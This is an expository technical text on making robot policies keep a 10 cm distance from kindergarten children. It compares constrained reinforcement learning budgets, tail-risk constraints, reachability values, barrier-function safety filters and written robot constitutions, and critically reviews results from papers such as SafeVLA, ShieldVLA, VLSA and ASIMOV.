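A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps violations out of the reward altogether. The software records a separate cost, for example 1 for every time step in which the gap is below 10 cm, and engineers set a violation budget for the average total per episode, meaning one practice run. The problem is then to

maximise the expected reward, subject to: expected cost ≤ budget

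People who run a kindergarten can discuss a violation budget more easily than a penalty weight, because they can accept or reject "on average, at most one time step per delivery inside 10 cm", while a weight of 6 means nothing to them.

To solve the problem, most methods combine the two quantities into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

reward − multiplier × (cost − budget)

The multiplier acts like the penalty weight, but the training procedure adjusts it after each batch of episodes:

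new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − budget)

If an update would make the multiplier negative, the algorithm sets it to zero. Suppose the multiplier is 6, the average cost is 4, the budget is 1 and the step size is 0.5. The new multiplier is 6 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 7.5, so violations are penalized more heavily in the next batch. If the average cost then falls to 0.4, the multiplier drops to 7.2.

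Engineers no longer have to work out how much time each shortcut saves, because the multiplier keeps rising until the robot takes few enough of them. But the robot still trades safety for time, because the multiplier falls whenever violations are below the budget, which makes shortcuts more attractive again. As long as shortcuts save time, a robot trained this way will tend to use up its budget.

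With a budget of zero, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because the measured cost can't be negative. Under the gap reading of the rule, a simulated child who runs into a waiting robot also adds to the cost. Each such accident permanently raises the multiplier, and the robot may eventually freeze. Engineers who want a zero budget should count only violations that the robot could have avoided.

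Wang and colleagues also trained their humanoid with a cost of 1 whenever an obstacle was closer than 0.8 m and a budget of zero. Their method multiplies any excess over the budget by a fixed weight. Two constrained versions spent 1.2 s and 0.8 s less than 0.6 m from an obstacle, compared with 1.7 s for the version with a penalty. They got through the narrow passage in 33% and 60% of trials, while the penalty version always failed. The better one also received rewards for comfortable movement and used a cost that accounted for the robot's motion, so the budget alone doesn't explain its better results. Neither came near zero violations, even though the test counted only distances below 0.6 m, not the 0.8 m used in training.

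### What an average hides

If 99 episodes contain no violations and one contains 100 violating steps, the average cost per episode is 1 and the robot meets a budget of 1. At 15 steps a second, the robot spends almost 7 s of that one episode inside the buffer, perhaps with its arm pressing against a child. A second robot that comes within 10 cm of a child for one step in every episode has the same average cost.

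A tail-risk constraint distinguishes the two robots. The usual measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. Over 100 episodes, the first robot's worst five have costs of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so its CVaR is 20. The second robot's worst five have a cost of 1 each, so its CVaR is 1. With a limit of 1, only the second robot meets the constraint.

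A probability constraint limits the share of episodes that contain any violation. With a 5% limit, the first robot passes because only 1% of its episodes contain a violation, and the second fails because all of its episodes do. Which robot is acceptable therefore depends on the constraint. A kindergarten worried about long contact should choose the tail-risk constraint, though it can also impose both.

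Both constraints make training harder. A CVaR over the worst 5% uses only five of every 100 episodes to estimate the cost, so it needs many more episodes for an equally reliable estimate. A probability constraint counts an episode as failed once the gap drops below 10 cm, and it treats a robot that goes on to hit the child the same as one that stops at 9 cm, so engineers also need to keep an ordinary cost or a collision penalty. Neither constraint helps with an event that never occurs in practice runs. If a robot pins a child against a wall once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 100 has a 99% chance of containing no example.

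### SafeVLA: a budget for a general robot model

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a violation budget to train a vision-language-action model. They started with SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation, and let it practise in AI2-THOR, a simulator with realistic-looking rooms. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one from elsewhere in the house. They tested each task in 171 to 200 houses that the robot had not seen in training.

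The rules were predicates, formulas that give 1 for unsafe behaviour and 0 otherwise. Two of them cover unsafe behaviour in a single step, namely colliding in a tight corner and touching dangerous equipment such as a gas canister. The other three cover behaviour over several steps, namely hitting an obstacle the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, damaging fragile things near the target, and making an unstable object fall. Each violation has a cost of 1, which the software adds at the last step of the unsafe sequence for the three longer predicates.

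All of these hazards are objects or features of a room, not children. The robot's base also moves in 20 cm steps, so the same set-up could not teach it to stop precisely at the kindergarten's 10 cm buffer.

The predicate for unstable objects is related to the table-edge rule but does not use distance. The simulator gives every object a tiny push and marks those that move noticeably as unstable. A full can 2 cm from the edge would probably barely move and so count as stable, although a child who bumps the table could still knock it down.

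Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same starting model for task success alone. They also tested FLaRe-RS, the reward-shaping baseline, which subtracts the safety costs from the reward as penalties. The table shows the average cost per episode and the share of tasks completed:

| Method | Find: cost | Find: success | Pick up: cost | Pick up: success | Fetch: cost | Fetch: success |
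|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe (no safety term) | 12.356 | 82.2% | 7.076 | 91.2% | 43.364 | 60.5% |
| FLaRe-RS (penalty) | 4.755 | 75.0% | 7.496 | 91.8% | 18.19 | 45.0% |
| SafeVLA (budget) | 1.854 | 86.5% | 0.372 | 92.8% | 8.084 | 63.7% |

Another table in the paper gives SafeVLA's fetching cost as 8.984, but the overall reduction of 83.58% that the paper reports agrees with 8.084.

The penalty in FLaRe-RS had almost no effect when the robot picked things up. When the robot fetched things, the penalty more than halved the cost, but the robot completed far fewer tasks. FLaRe-RS is only one version of a penalty, so Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed weights. The adjustable multiplier achieved a higher success rate than any of those weights that met the same budget. The multiplier rose quickly at first, and the cost usually fell below the limit within about a million training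 steps. After that, training mainly improved the robot's performance on the task.

SafeVLA still broke a rule about twice per search and eight times per fetching task. For fetching, 20% of FLaRe's violations in testing is about 8.7, so the robot used nearly its whole budget. A budget set as a fraction of an unsafe robot's violations also isn't based on how many violations are acceptable. If FLaRe had broken rules twice as often, the same 20% would have allowed twice as many violations.

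The worst runs improved along with the average, even though the budget limited only the average. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues plotted, SafeVLA's highest total cost was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. The researchers leave constraints based on CVaR to future work. When the tasks were practically impossible, FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, often because it collided repeatedly, while SafeVLA's stayed at 2.20. SafeVLA tended to explore for a while and then largely stop moving, which is a good response when the task can't succeed.

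When all five kinds of violation are added into one total, a rare kind can become more frequent while the total falls. SafeVLA had a much lower cost for corner collisions than FLaRe (0.535 compared with 7.790), but a higher cost for dangerous equipment (0.065 compared with 0.020). Zhang and colleagues describe improvement in every category, which is true only in comparison with the starting model. Touching dangerous equipment, such as a gas canister, is so rare that it hardly affects the total. A kindergarten robot with one budget for bumping into chairs and children could meet it by bumping into fewer chairs, so children need a separate budget.

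The predicate for obstacles out of view could also encourage the robot to look away, because it counts collisions with obstacles the robot saw earlier but not with ones it never saw. Other predicates may still catch these collisions, and Zhang and colleagues don't report any robot exploiting this gap.

The SafeVLA paper also used GPT-4 to study records of unsafe runs and propose new predicates, such as getting stuck in doorways or knocking objects down. SafeVLA's costs were lower than FLaRe's on all five new predicates tested, which the paper presents as evidence that the model had learned a general idea of safety. But the original predicates covered 95% to 100% of the violations that the new ones found, so the robot had already trained against nearly all of them.

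The choice of training rooms mattered as much as the formula. When Zhang and colleagues used the same budget method in simplified single rooms without the special hazards, the safety cost of finding objects rose from 1.854 to 5.01, slightly more than with the penalty in FLaRe-RS, and the success rate fell to 64.5%. A robot can learn to avoid children only if children get in its way during training. Changing the colours of the walls, floors and other surfaces raised the safety cost of fetching objects to 15.337. The paper also reports that a real two-armed robot avoided obstacles while picking up objects, but it gives no violation counts.

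### SafeDojo: a budget on predicted contact

SafeVLA's robot had to cause violations in a simulator, and somebody had to program each predicate. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses learned models in place of the simulator and the programmed predicates. A video model predicts what the camera would see during a proposed arm movement. One network then scores whether the predicted images show success, and another estimates the probability at each step that the arm will touch an obstacle. For each group of tasks, *SafeDojo* trained these models on 1,500 simulated runs, half of which contained collisions.

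The cost of a predicted run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If an arm is certain to touch an obstacle for four steps and otherwise stays clear, the cost is 4/16 = 0.25, and a longer harmless stretch doesn't lower it. However, the method limits only the average cost across runs. The budget is 0.2, so one run in five could have a cost of 1 if the other four had a cost of zero.

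*SafeDojo* generates 16 attempts from the same starting situation and compares each attempt's reward and cost with the group average. It then multiplies the cost comparison by the adjustable multiplier and subtracts the result from the reward comparison. If all 16 attempts are equally dangerous, every cost comparison is zero and even a very large multiplier has no effect, so the method depends on some attempts being safer than others.

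In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, a robot trained with *SafeDojo*'s method completed 53.25% of the tasks without touching an obstacle, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method on the same starting model. When the obstacles stood along the arm's path, an arrangement not used in training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.5%. On real robot arms, *SafeDojo* reports that its method completed the task safely in 35 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for SafeVLA's method. These trials used a box as the obstacle and covered five tasks, with only ten trials per task for each method.

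The adjustable multiplier did not make the starting weight unimportant. On one simulated task, the share of safe successes depended heavily on it:

| Starting weight | Safe successes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 26% |

Training made only 20 to 100 updates, each of which changed the weight very little. With a step size of 0.05 and a predicted cost of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.005 per update, so a weight of 0.6 would still be 0.5 after 20 updates. With the weight fixed at 0.3, safe successes fell only from 48% to 46%. That difference may be a single run, since the results for single tasks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs each.

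The predicted cost was also a poor guide to actual collisions. At the end of training it averaged 0.101, about half the budget, but on the same task the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of test runs. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget on predicted cost doesn't show that the robot meets the real constraint. As with overestimated distances, training tends to pick movements whose cost the model underestimates.

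The labels behind these predictions record only whether the arm touched something, so the child-distance rule would need new labels that assign 1 to any gap below 10 cm. The video model would also have to predict where a child will step next, whereas the obstacles in these tests did not move.

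## Keeping the distance at every moment: reachability, barrier functions and filters

Penalties and budgets apply only once a robot is inside the buffer, and by then its last chance to brake in time may be well past. Suppose an arm moves straight towards a sitting child at 0.5 m/s and needs 5 cm to stop. At a distance of 13 cm, its safety margin is +3 cm, so it complies with the rule. But even if it brakes immediately and as hard as it can, it will stop 8 cm from her, so it will break the rule unless it can swerve.

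At 0.1 m/s the same arm needs only 2 mm to stop, so from 13 cm away it can still obey the rule. To comply at every moment, a robot needs a number that depends on its speed as well as its distance from the child.

### The best outcome still available

That number is the reachability value, the worst future safety margin under the best available behaviour:

value = the highest result, over all policies, of (smallest margin from now on)

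For an arm that can only brake in a straight line, the value is the margin minus the stopping distance. It is 3 − 5 = −2 cm at the higher speed and 3 − 0.2 = +2.8 cm at the lower one. A negative value means no policy can now prevent a violation. The value is also the robustness score of the gap reading for the best run still possible.

When the child can move, engineers have to decide what she might do. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats outside influences on the robot as an opponent who always makes the worst move within a stated limit. If that opponent is a child who can walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s indefinitely, and the robot is slower, she will reach it wherever they start. The value is then −10 cm in every position, which is correct under the gap reading but useless for training.

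Under the standstill reading, the calculation gives a sensible answer. In the example with the separation formula, the arm can no longer avoid breaking the rule if it is still moving at 0.5 m/s towards a walking child less than 0.68 m away.

### Carrying the worst margin backwards

For a simple robot, software can divide all positions and speeds into a grid and calculate the value for every cell. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with ten steps for each has 10¹⁴ cells, too many to calculate one by one. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a network that estimates the value from practice runs.

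A network that predicts total cost learns by adding the present cost to the predicted future cost. For the reachability value, the sum becomes a minimum:

value now = min(margin now, value after the best next action)

If a run ends at −1 cm, this update passes the −1 back one step at a time until it reaches a step where the robot could have acted differently.

In this form the update has a flaw. Suppose a robot stands still with a margin of +5 cm, and the network starts from a wrong guess of −3. The update gives min(5, −3) = −3, so the guess confirms itself and the network never corrects it. Fisac and colleagues' remedy is to mix in a little of the present margin:

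value now = (1 − γ) × margin now + γ × min(margin now, value after the best next action)

The discount γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, the equation for the standing robot has only one solution, +5, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the original value as γ approaches 1.

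The mixture also makes distant trouble look smaller. Suppose a robot is already braking as hard as it can and will still end up 1 cm inside the buffer:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (at rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (cm) | +14 | +9 | +5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| True value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | −0.65 | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Value with γ = 0.95 | +0.67 | −0.04 | −0.51 | −0.80 | −0.95 | −1 |

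With γ = 0.95, the value at step 1 is positive, although the violation is certain. The error comes from the formula, so more training data wouldn't remove it. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted versions alter what the value means, and proposes an update that preserves the boundary between safe and lost states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that the best action under the discounted value may conflict with the truly best one, and that a good estimate takes many samples.

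### ShieldVLA: a margin from pictures

The update needs a margin at every step, but a general robot model works from camera images, most of which come without measured distances. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, get the margin from a VLM instead. During training, Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, looks at each image and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of several hazards. For a small wheeled robot there are five:

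| Hazard | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Heading | Is the robot moving towards an obstacle? | 4 |
| Contact | Is the robot touching an obstacle now? | 5 |
| Occlusion | How much of the obstacle is hidden? | 2 |
| Clearance | How much room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The prompt describes what each level means. For proximity, 0.3 means a small obstacle at a comfortable distance, and 1.0 means one that dominates the picture. Tayal and Nambi prefer separate questions to a single rating from 1 to 10 because the descriptions keep the scale consistent across pictures and they can trace an error to one question.

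The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, in the order of the table, give a severity of 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 7.8 out of 19. This number has no natural zero, so a calibration step has to find the boundary between safe and unsafe. It uses one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened, and copies that label to every image in the episode. A logistic regression then fits two numbers, a and b, that turn severity into the probability that an image comes from an unsafe episode. The margin is

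margin = −(a × severity + b)

With made-up values of a = 0.5 and b = −4, a severity of 7.8 gives a margin of +0.1 and a severity of 12 gives −2. The margin is zero where the fitted probability is 50%.

Copying an episode's label to all its images is crude, because if a robot drives safely for 50 seconds and then hits a chair, all the images from those 50 seconds count as unsafe. The calculation also no longer uses the 10 cm. The VLM estimates proximity from how much of the picture the obstacle fills, and a toddler fills less of it than an adult at the same distance. For the child-distance rule, the 10 cm would be used only when someone decides which episodes to label as unsafe.

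Tayal and Nambi checked how well the scores separate safe from unsafe images. They measured the probability that a random unsafe image gets a worse score than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. On difficult images from the wheeled robot shortly before contact, the scorer reached 0.51. They then used a larger VLM to generate two more questions from pairs of images that the scorer had ranked in the wrong order. Adding these questions raised the result to 0.61. In a household simulation, the result was 0.55.

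These are poor results, and the choice of scorer made little difference to the trained robot. With a 2-billion-parameter version of the VLM, which scored 0.50 on the original questions and 0.55 on the extended set, the wheeled robot succeeded in 56% of runs at an average cost of 7.59. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it succeeded in 54% at a cost of 6.90. Accurate judgements of distance are therefore unlikely to explain ShieldVLA's results.

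### A gate between the task and the rule

The calibrated margins train a safety critic, a network that estimates the reachability value of an image combined with a proposed movement. SafeVLA weighs task and safety against each other in every update. ShieldVLA uses the critic as a gate between two kinds of update:

- If the value of the policy's movement is above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward.
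- Otherwise, training ignores the task and shifts the movement in whichever direction raises the value.

For a delivery past a child, this means that training no longer trades seconds against centimetres. While the robot can still keep the rule, the updates optimise only the delivery. Once the critic flags a movement, saved time cannot offset it in that update. A multiplier still strengthens the safety updates when the average cost exceeds a budget. For the fetching task, the budget was 8.67 per episode, about the same as SafeVLA's. The finished policy runs without the VLM or the critic.

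Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments, with 200 runs in each. They count a run as a success if the robot reached its goal without any violation, although in an appendix they define success for the simulated car as reaching the goal.

| Environment | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
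| Wheeled robot driving to a ball | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

The paper reports an average gain in success of 0.13, which matches its table. It also reports 57% lower cost, but in the table the reductions in the five environments average 47%, and the summed costs fall by 55%.

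ShieldVLA is better in every row, and retraining it from three different random starts changed its success rates by only a few percentage points. But about a third of its runs still failed in the best environment, and about two thirds in the worst. For the wheeled robot, the cost is the number of 0.1 s time steps spent within an obstacle's 60 cm radius, so a cost of 6.90 means that the robot spent an average of 0.7 s per run where it should never be. Training with a condition meant to hold at every moment still produced a robot that regularly broke it. Tayal and Nambi therefore call their safety claims empirical. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot, and none of the environments contained a person.

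They also replaced the VLM's graded margin with a binary signal, +1 for safe and −5 for a collision, and kept everything else the same:

| Environment | Binary: success | Binary: cost | Graded: success | Graded: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31% | 2.80 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 1.60 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 7.14 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Arm past a cylinder | 25% | 1.20 | 45% | 3.50 |

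The paper's text reports that task performance collapses with the binary signal in three of the four environments, but its table shows a large drop in success in only two. Success is slightly lower in navigation and higher in fetching. In the two environments with the large drop, the binary signal also cut the cost by more than half, and a kindergarten might well prefer a robot that fails more deliveries but intrudes less.

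When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic for the wheeled robot but used its value as an ordinary penalty instead of a gate, success fell from 54% to 33%, while the cost rose only from 6.90 to 7.80. The gate therefore mainly helped the robot finish its task. In the car environment, training on the true distance instead of the VLM's scores raised success from 32% to 38% and lowered the cost from 1.30 to 1.13.

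### Limiting how fast the gap may close

The reachability value marks where the robot must act but places no restriction on it before that point. A control barrier function works more gradually, by allowing less speed towards the child the closer she is. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, here the safety margin in metres, and require

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

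The number α sets how cautious the robot is. With α = 1 per second and a gap of 30 cm, h is 0.20 m, so the gap may close at up to 0.20 m/s. The speed limit falls to 0.05 m/s at 15 cm and to zero at 10 cm. A robot that starts at 30 cm and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed is 17 cm away after one second and 11 cm away after three, and it never comes closer than 10 cm.

Now suppose the child walks towards the robot at 1 m/s when the gap is 30 cm. The condition lets the gap close at no more than 0.20 m/s, so the robot has to retreat at 0.80 m/s or faster. If its top speed is 0.5 m/s, no action satisfies the condition. The margin is then not a control barrier function for this robot, because the definition requires that some available action satisfy the condition in every safe state. Changing α doesn't fix this, because at exactly 10 cm the allowance is zero for any α, and the robot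 would have to retreat as fast as the child walks.

Limited braking can cause the same problem even when the child sits still. With α = 10 per second, the arm is allowed to approach at 2 m/s when the gap is 30 cm. An arm that decelerates at 2.5 m/s², as in the examples above, needs 80 cm to stop from that speed. Subtracting the stopping distance from h fixes this and, for this simple arm, turns the margin into the reachability value.

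For robots with many joints or camera input, nobody can write h down, and engineers train a network to supply it. A common loss has three parts, each averaged over its own set of examples:

- for states labelled safe: max(0, ε − h)
- for states labelled unsafe: max(0, ε + h)
- for recorded movements: max(0, ε − rate of change of h − α × h)

The first two terms make h positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, much like Ravula and Ramesh's collision score. The third penalises every recorded movement in which h falls too fast. If h drops from 0.20 to 0.17 in a tenth of a second, its rate is −0.30 per second. With α = 1 the limit is −0.20, so this movement adds 0.10 + ε to the loss. Without the small positive number ε, a network could bring the whole loss to zero by outputting h = 0 everywhere.

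Engineers have to take lost states into account when they label the examples. If they label the arm that is 13 cm from the child and moving at 0.5 m/s as safe, the first part of the loss pushes h up at that state, while the third part pushes it down because every possible continuation ends in a violation. A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold for the examples.

### Correcting a finished policy

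The barrier condition can serve as a safety filter without any change to the policy. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for

the action closest to the proposed one for which the rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If a child is sitting 30 cm away and the policy proposes to move towards the child at 0.5 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s, the filter with α = 1 reduces the approach speed to 0.20 m/s and keeps the sideways speed the same. The filter does not change a proposal that already meets the condition.

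*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter after an existing VLA. A VLM uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate its surface. The software encloses the object and the robot's gripper each in an ellipsoid, and h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The filter's correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

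To test it, they built SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated runs in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. With the arm free to move and rotate, the unfiltered VLA avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs and the filtered one in 68.9%. Task success, counted regardless of collisions, rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

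Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot collide if the VLM picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the gripper and that obstacle. About three in ten runs still contained a collision. They attribute this mainly to perception errors, but also to the filter not covering the rest of the arm.

Two design choices would be dangerous around children. The filter protects only one object at a time, so a second child would be unprotected. The software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre before fitting the ellipsoid. This is meant to remove stray measurements, but it could also remove the points on the hand of a child reaching towards the robot.

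Many current VLAs turn random numbers into a movement over several steps, a technique called flow matching. A later method, presented in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), applies the barrier condition during these steps instead of correcting the finished movement. The paper reports 82.81% of SafeLIBERO runs without a collision and 81.62% task success, which is better than a filter that corrects single actions.

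*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner et al., 2025) uses a layer called ATACOM. It reshapes the set of possible actions so that whatever the policy proposes becomes a movement that respects the constraints, whereas the filters above search for the nearest permitted action. ATACOM requires a model of how the robot moves, and the constraints must be known formulas that are continuously differentiable, meaning that their slopes never jump. The slope of the distance to the nearest child jumps when a different child becomes the nearest, but engineers can avoid this problem by giving each child a separate constraint.

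On a real arm that put fruit and balls into a box, every run with the layer was safe, while the same policy without it often hit the table or knocked obstacles over. The average time for a successful run rose from 23 to 25 s with the layer. In one task, where a tennis ball lay about 10 cm from a large cardboard box that the arm had to avoid, it rose from 23 to 30 s. Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around the obstacles by hand, so the experiment tests how well the layer enforces a given constraint, but not whether a robot could find the constraint by itself.

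### Telling a filter about a new hazard

A written formula covers only hazards that somebody knew in advance. Santos and colleagues let a person add a hazard while the robot is driving, with a sentence such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the software marks it on the floor plan and updates the reachability value. The update starts from the old value, which saves time because most of the room hasn't changed. The filter lets the robot follow its planner until it is about to enter a state from which it could no longer avoid a hazard, then takes over with the safest available action.

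In a simulated home gym, the update took 3 s. The robot avoided the exercise mat when the command came after 6 or 9 s of driving. When the command came after 12 s, the robot was already too close and drove onto the mat, but the filter still steered it off as quickly as possible. On a real robot, the filter kept the taped area clear, and the drive took 26 s, compared with 18 s for a planner that cut through the area.

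The size of the marked area also depended on the wording. It was 0.83 times the size of the real area for "floormat and weights", but four times as large for "exercise station", covering most of the room. A teacher who says "stay away from the play corner" might get either result, and can't tell which unless the robot displays the area.

This works for mats and spills because they don't move. A child walking at 1.6 m/s would cover almost 5 m in the 3 s the update took. Santos and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot don't expect to touch each other, which rules out handing over a cup.

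### Training the rule in, or filtering it out

Researchers disagree about whether training should enforce the rule. Tölle and colleagues argue that no amount of training data can guarantee compliance, and that a policy would need unsafe demonstrations to learn to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. In their simulated air hockey experiment, a robot trained only on safe demonstrations still violated its limits heavily, while the same policy with ATACOM stayed within them. Hu and colleagues object to the amount of computation that retraining requires. The fetching policy in ShieldVLA took about 700 hours of GPU time, whereas a filter can be added to an existing policy.

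Tayal and Nambi object that a filter doesn't change the policy itself. In their household navigation test, a fixed policy with a filter had a lower cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 compared with 1.44), but it succeeded in only 24% of runs, compared with 45% for a policy with no protection. Hu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Their filter sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the policy's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically. The filter also looks only one step ahead, so it may repeatedly slow the robot down in front of a child when another route would have been more sensible.

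Much of this conflict disappears if the policy trains with the filter switched on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training this way does not lower the reward the policy can eventually reach, provided the filter is perfect, meaning that it intervenes only when an action would lead to a lost state. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it gets the same reward with or without the filter. With the filter on, any other policy also behaves safely and so cannot get more. In their simulated tests, the robots committed no violations during training and did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

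Real filters are stricter than the theorem requires. With α = 1, the barrier condition limits the arm to 0.20 m/s at a gap of 30 cm, although the arm could stop in time from 1 m/s. The proof assumes that every run starts in a state from which the robot can stay safe. A robot in a kindergarten can't guarantee this, because a child may run at it while it is waiting.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, deal with that case. Their filter is a network, and its training loss is

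(change to the proposed action)² + λ × max(0, predicted worst harm + δ)

Harm is the negative of the margin, δ is a small allowance, and λ grows during training until safety dominates. As long as a safe action exists, the filter learns to make the smallest change that makes the action safe. When none exists, the second term can't reach zero, but the loss still favours the action with the least harm. A barrier filter has no solution in this case, because no action meets its condition. The robot that needs to retreat at 0.80 m/s but can manage only 0.5 m/s should probably still retreat at 0.5 m/s, and this loss would teach it to do so.

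Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to keep clear of a person, represented by boxes. While walking, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the task reward it earned without a filter. When a strong push made it impossible to both stay upright and keep its distance, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. The researchers also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

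A policy trained through a filter may never learn to slow down near children by itself. The task reward contains no safety term, so proposing to drive straight at a child doesn't lower the policy's reward as long as the filter always corrects the action. If the detector then misses a child behind a chair, the filter doesn't intervene, and the policy hasn't learned to avoid the child either. Engineers could subtract a small penalty from the reward for each correction, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions. That would bring back the weight that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary, but a badly chosen weight would do less damage here, because the filter still corrects unsafe actions whenever it detects the child.

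## Giving the rule to a general robot model as text

Instead of adding a condition to the 10 cm formula for every hot drink and every handover, engineers can leave the rule in words and let a general model apply it:

*Stay at least 10 cm away from children. Keep further away if you are carrying anything hot or sharp. You may hand a child a cup if a teacher has asked you to.*

A nursery teacher can read and correct this text, and it applies to things it doesn't mention, such as a pan of soup. But a model now has to work out what the text requires in the scene the robot's cameras show.

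The simplest method is to put the text in the prompt, the written input the model receives along with the images. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a teacher's correction takes effect at once. Engineers can also fine-tune the model on examples of written rules applied correctly, or give the text to a second model, which checks each action the first proposes and blocks any that break a rule.

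The text of the rule often goes to a planner rather than to the policy that moves the arm. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, is a vision-language model that plans a task step by step and leaves the movements to a separate vision-language-action model (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Such a planner can apply the rule when it chooses or interrupts a step, but it doesn't steer the arm during the step.

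### Constitutions made from hospital reports

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to judge what a robot should do. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such lists automatically from real-world data. They also built the ASIMOV Benchmark to test models' judgement. Text and image generators helped them turn real scenes and hospital injury reports into the benchmark's 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

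The best alignment rate on the benchmark was 84.3%, reached with generated constitutions. This was higher than with no constitution or a human-written one. The rate measures how often a model's judgements match the benchmark's accepted answers, not how often a robot moves safely. About one judgement in six still disagreed with the accepted answer.

Kindergarten staff would probably write their own constitution, but given the comparison with human-written constitutions, they might do better to start from a generated list and edit it. Sermanet and colleagues consider constitutions a good way to govern robots because people can read and change them.

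### Knowing the danger and pointing at it anyway

In September 2025, Google DeepMind followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which contains a task closer to the child-distance rule. The model receives an image and a written physical limit of the robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". It must point to the objects the robot may handle by giving their image coordinates. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, had people draw boxes around the objects that break the limit. If the model places even one point inside one of these boxes, it counts as a violation.

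The GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested on 164 pairs of limits and images had violation rates between 38.6% and 75%. Limits involving the gripper caused the most violations, accounting for 26.1% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 20% of GPT-5's. Unsuitable materials accounted for another 20% of GPT-5's. In one example, a robot with a simple clamp was not allowed to lift anything that would swing round in it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grip.

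These three models did far better when the danger was described in words. Given short descriptions based on hospital reports, they correctly named the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. When they had to recognise risks in video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. All three models are now more than a year old, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between describing a danger and spotting it in a picture is relevant to a 10 cm rule.

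Jindal and colleagues then fine-tuned a Gemini Robotics model on just 200 further pairs. Each training example included a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, in three steps:

1. List every object in the image.
2. Mark each object as satisfying the limit or breaking it.
3. Point to the objects that satisfy it.

Training first rewarded the model for reproducing both the trace and the answer. Reinforcement learning then penalized any answer that contained a point inside a forbidden box. The resulting model had a lower violation rate than any major model tested. Its traces became half as long, and its general accuracy at pointing hardly changed.

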